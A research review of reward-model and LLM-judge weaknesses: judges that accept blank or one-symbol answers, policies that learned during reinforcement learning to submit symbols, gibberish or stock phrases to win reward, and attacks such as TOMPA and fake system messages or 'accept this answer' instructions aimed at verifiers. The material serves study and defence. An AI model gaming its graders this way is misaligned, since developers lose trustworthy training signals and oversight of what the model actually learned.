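Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search could make a model look more robust than it is. Random edits like those in reWordBench, which sample only a few of the possible changes, may therefore overstate robustness. But the edits in Tamber and colleagues' study are visible, and hundreds of them together can leave a text closer to gibberish than to a disguised answer, so a successful attack of this kind is not evidence that one zero-width space would change a score.

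*Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical argument, and measures how the score of a single solution changes when it is edited. It compares harmless edits with real errors, which gives a reference point for judging the size of score changes caused by rewording, but not of those caused by hidden characters.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
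|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented content | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rephrasing shifted the Qwen model's score about 1% as much as changing the numbers did. The Skywork model distinguished less sharply between wording and content, and shorter wording lowered its score about a quarter as much as invented content did.

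These averages include some gains. Reordering changed the Qwen model's score by −0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 35% of the reorderings would have raised the score.

The third study, *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines how much scores vary between equally good answers. In one example, with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who didn't win, got −18.8. The spread among correct answers was thus larger than many of the gaps between right and wrong ones.

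They measure this with two probabilities. One is the chance that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance ε. The other, called specificity, is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. The tolerance has to suit the model. In the Wimbledon example they used 3 for the Skywork model and 0.008 for ArmoRM, whose scores all lay between 0.03 and 0.09. A shift of 0.05 would be trivial for Skywork but would span most of ArmoRM's range, so raw shifts from different reward models can't be compared without accounting for each model's scale.

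Ordinary benchmarks can miss low specificity completely. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a model in which each level of quality has an average score and neighbouring levels are a distance s apart. Irrelevant features move each score up or down by less than s/2, with every amount equally likely. Answers of different quality never change places, so the model ranks them perfectly. Two equally good answers nevertheless differ by more than a fraction ε of s with probability

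(1 − ε)².

For ε = 0.1, that is 81%. If a hidden character shifted the score by a tenth of a quality level, the shift would be smaller than the score difference between most pairs of equally good answers, and might be hard to notice in a sample of scores. It could still matter in training if it pushed every response's score in the same direction, since a policy can learn a small, consistent advantage.

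The table compares what each study changed and what it measured.

| Study | What changed | Where | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Spaces, homoglyphs, typos and others | Usually both responses, often the prompt | Ranking accuracy, with charts of scores |
| *Reward Auditor* | Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | Confidence in the better answer |
| Christian and colleagues | A leading space | A one-word response | Score |
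| Interconnects | Batch size | No text | Accuracy and average scores |
| Tamber and colleagues | Visible characters and words | Rejected response only | Whether it outscores the preferred one |
| Tamber and colleagues | An inserted sentence | Preferred response only | Whether its score rises |
| *Reward Under Attack* | Wording or correctness | One solution | Change in score |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | The answer itself | Equally good responses | Whether scores fall within a tolerance |

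None of these studies inserted a hidden character into one full-length response and compared the change in score with the gap between good and bad answers. The experiment would take little compute. Researchers could take a few thousand pairs from an existing benchmark, record the score gap r_w − r_l between the better and worse response in each, and insert one zero-width space, no-break space or homoglyph into the worse response. They could then report the change in its score as a fraction of the gap, the share of insertions that raised the score, and the share that reversed the ranking.

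Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. Scoring the unedited text in several batches would measure the numerical noise. Comparing with a harmless visible edit, such as a synonym, would show whether hidden characters have any special effect. Logging the token IDs would confirm that normalization had not removed the character before it reached the model.

The character's position and the number of copies would also need to vary, because an average near zero could hide one position in 50 that reliably raised the score.

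## Judges that accept a blank or one-symbol answer

Many judges that check responses against a reference answer wrongly accept responses that contain no answer. A judge could make this error without also preferring real answers with extra spaces, or the reverse, so evidence of one error is not evidence of the other.

### The training run that exposed the problem

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The reward was 1 if the judge answered YES and 0 if it answered NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point surged.

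The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies as correct.

The run had a KL penalty, but a weak one, with β = 0.01. At that strength, a token that training has made a thousand times likelier costs about 0.07, which is small next to a reward of 1. (The software also normalized rewards, so the comparison is rough.)

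More than 99% of the policy's replies were opening phrases of this kind, which anyone reading a sample would notice. Zhao and colleagues added blanks and single symbols later to test how widespread the problem was, not because the policy had learned to submit blanks.

### Ten responses with no answer in them

In these tests, the judge receives a question, a response and a reference answer, and must output YES if the response's final answer matches the reference and NO otherwise. The prompt for general-purpose models also tells them to output NO if the response is unclear or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues used ten responses:

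- a single blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
- "Solution" and its Chinese, Japanese and Spanish equivalents.

None of these answers can be correct, so the false positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge outputs YES. The questions came from five datasets. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover many fields, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic, MATH has high-school problems, and AIME has harder competition problems. The table gives the false positive rates for the blank-space answer.

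| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 3.1% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 28.6% | 53.4% | 66.8% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 29.0% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
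| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 56.2% |

MATH results alone would be misleading for several judges. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank on more than half of the MATH problems but on 0.0% of the 6,000 multi-subject questions. Compared with MATH, Qwen2.5-72B did much worse on GSM8K and much better on AIME. Sampling error can't explain these gaps, since the standard error is below one percentage point for MATH and below two for AIME, the smallest dataset.

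Acceptance rates also vary by symbol. On MATH, General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank 66.8% of the time but a full stop only 1.3%. Claude accepted a colon on 53.6% of problems and a comma on 9.6%. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 42.6%, more often than it accepted a blank. A developer who tests only one empty response could easily miss another that the judge accepts.

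Testing a judge on ordinary answers doesn't reveal whether it will accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 real responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet it accepted the ten empty responses 66.8% of the time on average.

Some model-based judges largely avoid this weakness. A 7-billion-parameter judge that other researchers fine-tuned on 160,000 graded responses averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose model it was built from, although the two used different prompts. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges, called Master-RMs, stayed close to zero.

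### Model size

Larger judges sometimes had higher false positive rates than smaller ones. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-parameter version had the lowest rate, but its agreement with human graders was little better than chance (kappa 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The same pattern appeared on all five datasets.

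Zhao and colleagues suggest a different mechanism for each stage. In their account, the smallest model detects only that the strings differ, so it rejects the answer. The next two detect loose similarities in meaning but can't check details, the middle two can compare answers properly, and the largest start solving the problem themselves. The evidence for these stages comes from one model family. LLaMA3's 8-billion and 70-billion versions had similar averages, 76.9% and 80.6%, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge.

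### Reasoning and voting

Judges might do better if they reason before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues had four judges explain their comparison step by step, sampled five verdicts for each question and took the majority. The table gives the average rate over the ten empty responses, first for an immediate verdict and then for reasoning with voting.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
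| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B was one of the more resistant judges when it answered immediately, but with reasoning and voting it became one of the easiest to fool on arithmetic. On the multi-subject questions, reasoning and voting cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 9.0% to 34.6%.

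Voting probably explains only a small part of this, because it only makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely. If each sample has a 60% chance of being YES, a majority of five is YES 68% of the time, and if the chance is 40%, that falls to 32%. The experiment changed the prompt and the sampling together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Removing the question

Leaving the question out of the prompt helped much more. The judge then had only the response and the reference to compare. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning.

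Zhao and colleagues recommend omitting the question for mathematics but are more cautious about other subjects, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

### Does the judge answer the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the problem itself, and compared the reference with its own solution. A judge that does this will output YES whenever it gets the problem right, whatever the response contains. They rarely saw other models do this openly, but they suspect that the same tendency explains the high false positive rates of the largest Qwen judges. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) presents this tendency as the root cause, which is a stronger claim than Zhao and colleagues made.

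If the explanation is right, a judge should accept an empty response about as often as it can solve the problem. The rates for judges that reasoned first fit this well. All four accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME, and the larger model in each family accepted them more often than the smaller one. On GSM8K, LLaMA3-70B's rate after reasoning stayed between 96.1% and 97.0% whichever empty response it was given. Its 57.4% rate on AIME looks higher than the share of problems a model of its generation could solve unaided, but the prompt included the reference answer, which could have steered its reasoning.

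This explanation fits immediate verdicts much less well. The LLaMA3 judges accepted a blank slightly more often as the problems got harder, and Claude accepted far more blanks on MATH than on simple arithmetic. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of AIME problems but the Japanese equivalent on only 12.9%, whereas a judge that ignored the response would have accepted both at similar rates. Qwen2.5-72B also had to output its verdict immediately, so it couldn't work through a competition problem first.

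A judge could also use a less demanding shortcut, checking whether the reference looks like a sensible answer to the question and approving the reference instead of the response. The judge wouldn't have to solve the question, but this shortcut would also disappear if the question were removed. Pairing a blank response with a wrong reference would help test for it, because a judge that was grading the reference should then output NO more often.

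In a related experiment with real answers, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the reference supplied. With randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. The worst failures were rejections of answers that matched the new reference. The loss almost vanished when the new reference agreed with what the judge believed. Judges of that generation therefore let their own knowledge override the comparison. This makes self-solving plausible, though rejecting a matching answer is a different error from accepting an empty one.

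GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same test. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models graded students' physics answers against deliberately false solutions. They tended to defer to the false solution, and sometimes gave a correct answer almost no marks because it differed from that solution. So self-solving is a weaker explanation for newer judges, at least when there is a real answer to grade.

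*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judging as solving the problem again, but only for judges that receive no reference and so have nothing else to compare the answer with.

### Other explanations

The judge might instead take the missing answer from the reference. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed strings such as "Solution" and "I don't know". In some cases the judge ignored the string and reconstructed a correct answer from the reference. Zhao and colleagues' prompt could encourage this, because it puts the reference directly after the response. If the response is "Thought process:", a correct answer follows it, and a judge that overlooked the heading between them would treat the two as a finished solution.

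This could explain why removing the question had so little effect on NaturalReasoning, where references are often long enough to be mistaken for a worked answer. But the multi-subject dataset also has long references, and the false positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell to 4.9% there. In mathematics, false positives nearly disappeared even though the reference stayed in the prompt, so reconstruction can't be the whole cause.

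A general lean towards YES probably contributes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that judges are good at recognizing correct answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, finds that model-based verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong answers. This lean is not a simple habit of saying yes, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for one and found that models tended to answer "no". A general lean also can't explain why General-Verifier accepts a blank fifty times as often as a full stop.

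The lack of a third verdict may make judges more likely to accept blank or one-symbol answers. *CompassVerifier* (2025) reports that general models often fail to notice truncated or repetitive responses, and argues for a separate "invalid" verdict. But Zhao and colleagues' prompt already told judges to reject incomplete responses, so the missing verdict can't be the main problem.

### Newer judges

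Zhao and colleagues' judges date from 2024 and 2025. Li, Wu and Liu (*AdvJudge-Zero*, 2025) tried the same ten responses on some slightly newer open models, counting a question as a failure if the judge accepted any of the ten. On MATH, the failure rate was 82.9% for Qwen3-30B, 68.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 60.7% for a small Gemma 3 model. These rates can't be compared with those for a single blank, because ten attempts per question give a higher figure than one. Automated searches have since found many other short strings that flip judges' verdicts from no to yes.

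*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two judges released in 2026 and some older ones with 14 empty or misleading responses on 471 mathematics problems. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted an opening brace and "Thought process:".

| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

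Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost no blank or one-symbol answers, and Qwen3.6-35B rejected nearly all of them except a single brace. None of the three judges was shown the question, so they can't have been solving the problem. The prompt also placed the reference before the response, so the judge can't have mistaken the reference for a continuation of the response. Why a single brace is accepted remains unexplained.

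These results also weaken the advice to omit the question. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' test but on only 12.1% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test. The two tests used different problems and different prompts. Zhao and colleagues demanded an immediate YES or NO, while Lyu and colleagues asked for a 1 or 0 and let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens. A false positive rate therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, and a developer who changes either needs to measure it again.

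None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), in which Claude Opus graded answers about solar-cell materials. With the reference in its prompt, it accepted about 0.1% of the wrong answers. But those were ordinary wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-72B also graded ordinary answers well, yet accepted most of the empty ones.

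## Whether policies discover these signals during reinforcement learning

An error in a reward model affects training only if the policy generates text that triggers it and the extra reward outweighs any KL penalty. Policies have exploited such errors with blank answers, single symbols, stock phrases and gibberish. None of the studies discussed here documents a policy doing so with hidden characters or extra spaces, although a small bonus for such an artifact could in principle be enough.

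### How far training can amplify a small bonus

For each prompt, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. For any two responses, Z cancels:

π*(y′) / π*(y) = π_ref(y′) / π_ref(y) × exp((r(y′) − r(y)) / β).

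Suppose adding an artifact to an answer raises its score by 0.405, the weight that the one-feature reward model learned from a 60% win rate. At β = 0.05, this bonus multiplies the odds of the answer with the artifact, relative to the same answer without it, by about 3,300. At β = 0.02, it multiplies them by about 600 million. The table shows how common an artifact becomes if it starts in one response per million and adds the same bonus to every response that contains it.

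| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of responses with the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 | 0.006% |
| 0.05 | 3,300 | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 6 × 10^8 | 99.8% |
| 0.005 | 1.5 × 10^35 | almost 100% |

The change from rare to universal is abrupt. An artifact that starts in one response per million needs a bonus of 13.8β to reach half of all responses. That is 0.69 at β = 0.05 and 0.28 at β = 0.02. An artifact that starts in 1% of responses needs a bonus of only 4.6β.

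Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the KL penalty with Gemma 2 2B and a scalar reward model. Raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the policy's win rate against its starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. At their default β of 0.005, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the policy beat its starting model in 0.37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Its average response length had grown from 899 to 2,008, but these figures don't show which features of the text the policy was exploiting.

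A strong KL penalty also limits real improvement. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write short stories. Adding a KL term to their method cut the trained model's win rate against the original from 73.9% to 50.5%, barely better than no training. Developers therefore have a reason to use a weak penalty or none. With no penalty, the policy that maximizes reward adds the artifact to every response, however small the bonus.

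### Finding the pattern in the first place

The formula describes where training would converge, but training may not get there, because a real policy learns only from the responses it samples. If a pattern has probability p per response, the chance that it appears at least once in N responses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million and N is one million, that chance is about 63%.

Some training runs sample more than a million responses, and others sample fewer. One run described below sampled 8,192 responses per step, so it passed a million after 123 steps. Fu and colleagues trained on about 33,000 prompts. If they sampled one response per prompt, a pattern that occurs in one of every million responses would have had a 3% chance of appearing even once.

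A policy will rarely learn to use an artifact from one appearance. GRPO reinforces a response only if it scores above its group's average. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the artifact and gets the bonus of 0.405, while differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of 1. The bonus raises that response's chance of beating the average from 50% to about 65%. If the standard deviation is 3, the chance is only about 55%. Training would therefore often make the artifact rarer after its first appearance.

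A judge that gives only 0 or 1 can produce a much clearer signal. Suppose seven real attempts fail and the judge accepts an eighth response containing only one symbol. The usual GRPO formula subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the symbol an advantage of 2.65 and each real attempt −0.38. This may be one reason the documented cases mostly involve judges.

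Many trainers also sample only from likely tokens. Fu and colleagues limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens and, within those, to the smallest set that held 90% of the probability. Motwani and colleagues used limits of 20 tokens and 80%. A zero-width space with a probability of one in a million at each position would almost never pass such a filter, so the policy might never try it. A second newline at the end of a paragraph could easily be likely enough to pass.

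Common patterns also spread faster. Motwani and colleagues analyse a small, idealized update and show that average quality changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. The proof also holds for any other bounded quantity, including whether a response contains an artifact. If the artifact appears in a share p of responses and adds b to the score, its share grows in proportion to p(1 − p)b. An artifact found in a tenth of responses would at first gain share 90,000 times faster than one found in a millionth of them.

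*Checking the Checkers* reports that Egashira and colleagues tested a similar prediction by adding errors to a checker for arithmetic tasks, so that it wrongly rewarded responses containing a trigger. Accuracy fell more when the trigger's average gain multiplied by its initial frequency was larger. With the trigger "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With "Certainly" as an opening word, it levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

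Two other experiments in the survey suggest when a policy might find a formatting artifact:

- Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias had less to do with the task. They never exploited the other two.
- Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained a reward hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

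A reward model's preference for a stray space has almost nothing to do with any task, so Wang's result suggests that a policy would discover it late or never. But Khalifa's result suggests that if a developer fine-tunes a model on web text containing no-break spaces, the policy may already produce them when reinforcement learning starts, and so could exploit the preference sooner.

### Policies that learned to submit symbols

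*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a policy that found such errors during ordinary training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts per step. A program with fixed rules compared each final answer with the reference. If the program rejected the answer, a small language model checked it again. This second check recovers correct answers in unexpected formats, such as 45° for π/4, but it also rewards any wrong answer that the language model accepts.

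They fine-tuned one of these language models from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using about 20,000 examples. On ordinary answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

As an independent check on the training reward, GPT-4o regraded responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The two agreed closely for about 450 iterations, or 3.7 million responses. Then the training reward surged. GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply, and training collapsed. Most successful exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of meaningless characters.

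An example of the verifier's reasoning helps explain why it can accept a lone brace. The correct answer was 0.3, and the policy had submitted only "{". The verifier completed the brace with the reference answer to get "{0.3}", then reasoned that a set with one element is equivalent to the number inside it. Judges that accept a brace but reject other symbols might be making the same mistake, though one example can't establish that.

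The problem recurred on other data. The training reward diverged upward from GPT-4o's grades at about step 400 on a second set of mathematics problems and after about 200 steps on general science questions. The science policy ended at 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training. A policy trained with the rules alone reached 41.4%.

Using the DeepSeek model without fine-tuning as the verifier did not lead to reward hacking in the same setup, although it too accepted many empty answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the verifier. The reward for doing so may also have been too low. In a separate test, this verifier accepted 23.6% of single symbols, while policies in these experiments earned rewards of around 0.5 by attempting the problems. Submitting a symbol every time would therefore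 have roughly halved the reward. Symbols would increase the reward only if the policy found one with a much higher acceptance rate, or used them only on problems it couldn't solve.

Completely blank answers have emerged in training too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a yes-or-no judge with ten random seeds. On MATH, five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five did not, so chance strongly influenced whether a policy collapsed. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, by contrast, the policy settled on a stock opening phrase.

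### Thirteen ways to submit a wrong answer

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with 13 types of response, none of which answered the question. These included symbols, random strings, single words such as "Correct", fake system messages, instructions to accept the answer, and claims that the answer was right. For each of 471 problems, the researchers picked one response of each type at random. The table shows how often six of the verifiers accepted four of the types, and their average acceptance rate over all 13.

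| Verifier | Single symbols | Random strings | Unusual Unicode letters | "The answer is correct" with an explanation | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | 23.6% | 20.8% | 13.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 24.4% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 1.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 9.6% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
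| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Testing the DeepSeek verifier on random strings would not have predicted everything the policy learned. Fine-tuning halved the rate at which the verifier accepted these strings, but the policy still learned to fool the fine-tuned version with gibberish. A policy can keep the few strings that work and build on them, so the average acceptance rate for random strings underestimates the risk.

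The Unicode column covers full-width letters, mathematical bold letters and small capitals. These characters look unusual but remain legible, and the responses written in them were wrong. The results therefore provide no evidence about a homoglyph hidden in a correct answer.

xVerify-3B-Ia gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues repeated the training run with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades at every reported step from 50 to 550. Accuracy on AIME problems reached 21.7% at the end, with no sign of a collapse. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunity to steer the verdict, and that training on yes-or-no labels teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features.

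This was one run, and the reported results stop only about 100 steps after the other verifier had failed. xVerify is also twice as large and was trained on different data, so something other than its lack of written reasoning may have protected it. General-Verifier does write out its reasoning, yet the policy trained with it on the second mathematics set averaged 60.6, compared with 58.7 for the policy trained with rules alone.

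### Odd tokens in trained policies

Motwani and colleagues report a result closer to a formatting artifact. They trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a judge that scored each one against a fixed rubric. In some stories, the trained policy inserted non-English tokens into English sentences. In their example, a stray string appears where the opening sentence should say how long a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

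They call this reward hacking, but they don't report scoring the stories with the stray tokens removed, so the tokens may not have increased the reward. The policy's outputs had also become less varied and more repetitive, and the stray tokens could be another side effect of that decline. If the sample stories used the same settings as training, each stray token was among the 20 most likely at its position, so it wasn't just an extremely unlikely token drawn by chance.

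In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check batches of responses from policies trained with scalar reward models for unusual punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsensical text. GPT-4o rarely found these in the Llama policies' responses. The smallest Qwen policy, however, learned to begin nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately".

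Hollinsworth and colleagues held the KL divergence near 0.15 in these runs, which left little room for a rare artifact to spread. If that figure covers a whole response, a pattern that started in one response per million could reach at most 1.7% of responses, whatever its reward bonus. If it is an average per token, the limit is much looser. GPT-4o was also checking for text that seemed unnatural, and might have missed a zero-width space in a fluent sentence.

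### Searching for gibberish on purpose

An attacker can avoid the exploration problem by giving the reward model strange text from the start. Zhang and colleagues did this with an attack called TOMPA. The policy writes an ordinary answer, and the software replaces each token ID according to a fixed table, decodes the new IDs into text, and sends that text to the reward model. The trainer then uses the score to update the policy on its original tokens. A fluent answer therefore reaches the reward model as gibberish, and training moves the policy toward answers whose gibberish versions score higher.

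The experiment used two tables. One kept the policy's token IDs but decoded them with another model family's tokenizer, so a Qwen policy's IDs became unrelated Llama tokens. The other randomly shuffled a vocabulary that the policy and reward model shared. Policies were trained against two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with 10,000 prompts from real conversations, responses of up to 2,048 tokens and no KL penalty. The results table shows the average scores on 100 new prompts and how often each kind of text outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

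| Text | Llama-based model | Outscored GPT-5 | Qwen-based model | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack with another tokenizer | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models do not overrate all strange text. Shuffled text from the untrained policy scored even lower with the Llama-based model, averaging −18.15. Training raised that average by more than 60 points. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning text repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

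Some of the repetition probably comes from the attack's design. In the version that used another tokenizer, software replaced any token ID too large for the Llama vocabulary with that vocabulary's last entry, a reserved special token. The printed example repeats that token's name many times. Reserved tokens may be poorly trained and so affect the score unpredictably. But they can't be essential to the attack, because the shuffled version left special tokens in place and scored even higher.

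Zhang and colleagues also cut the responses from the version with another tokenizer to shorter lengths and scored them. The shortest had negative scores. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but above +30 at the full 2,048. They conclude that the effect depends on length. However, the final 256 tokens could matter more than length, since training rewarded only complete responses and did not directly reward high scores for the earlier parts. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone would help separate the two explanations.

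The attack proves that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a standard training method can find it using only the scores, but not that a policy would find it in normal training. Normal training has no replacement table, so the policy would have to generate the gibberish itself, starting from a model that assigns such text extremely low probability.

A KL penalty would also discourage long gibberish. Suppose the reference model gave each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote that text would lose about 71 points at β = 0.005, far more than the 26 points by which the best attack beat GPT-5's answers. The actual penalty would be smaller, because repeated strings are easier to predict. But a hidden character that initially appears in one response per million would incur a penalty of only about 0.07 points at the same β, even if the policy added it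 to every response. A penalty strong enough to prevent long gibberish may therefore do very little to prevent a single hidden character.

Policies have exploited process reward models without any replacement table. In *Reward Under Attack*, a policy trained on these models' scores for mathematical reasoning earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. *Checking the Checkers* adds that 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's responses. That part of the gain depended on wording, which suggests that much of what a policy learns can be surface features. However, these features were visible, and the process reward models were meant to check logic.

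### Hidden characters and extra spaces

*Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies published up to September 2026 and mentions no policy that learned to add invisible characters or extra spaces. This is weak evidence that policies never learn to do so, because the paper mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, where a small bonus for a stray character seems most likely.

The closest cases in the survey involve checkers with fixed rules. Policies learned to add \boxed{} to their answers to satisfy one checker, and to answer in Chinese when another rejected correct answers in English. In one configuration of a mathematics checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. A policy trained with that checker might well learn to change its spacing, but it would do so to get credit for correct answers.

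A policy may gain little reward from these artifacts. In Christian and colleagues' lists of one-word answers, adding a leading space usually left the score unchanged, and in some pairs changed it by 1/32 of a point. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 1/32 would less than double an artifact's odds, but at β = 0.005 it would multiply them by about 500, which could make an already common artifact nearly universal.

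Invisible characters are probably hard for a policy to discover mainly because they are rare. Filters on unlikely tokens can keep the policy from ever sampling one, and even without a filter, a small reward bonus would be hard to distinguish from differences in quality. Neither problem applies to doubled spaces or trailing newlines, which policies can produce often enough to learn from. The KL penalty is a weaker obstacle because many developers use a small one or none, and one extra character adds little to it. Cleaning the text before scoring would remove the incentive entirely, but only decoding and re-encoding it would leave most extra spaces in place.

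Policies may also have learned such habits without anyone noticing. Researchers usually detect reward hacking when the reward rises while an independent measure of quality falls. A policy that adds a hidden character to good answers would earn more reward without making the answers worse, so the independent measure would stay level, and the text would look normal to anyone reading it. Developers could check for the habit by counting unusual characters and runs of spaces in responses saved from the start and end of training. If the counts had risen, they could remove the additions from the later responses and score them again to see whether the additions had been earning reward.

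## Cleaning the text before it is scored

A developer can keep an artifact from affecting the reward by removing it before the tokenizer runs. If f is the cleaning function, the reward for the policy's answer y to prompt x is r(x, f(y)). Any two answers that f turns into the same string get the same score, whatever the reward model learned from its preference data, and training can't guarantee that. But if f turns a right answer and a wrong one into the same string, they also get the same score.

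A full procedure has six steps:

1. Convert the text to a Unicode normalization form.
2. Remove invisible characters, or reject text that contains them.
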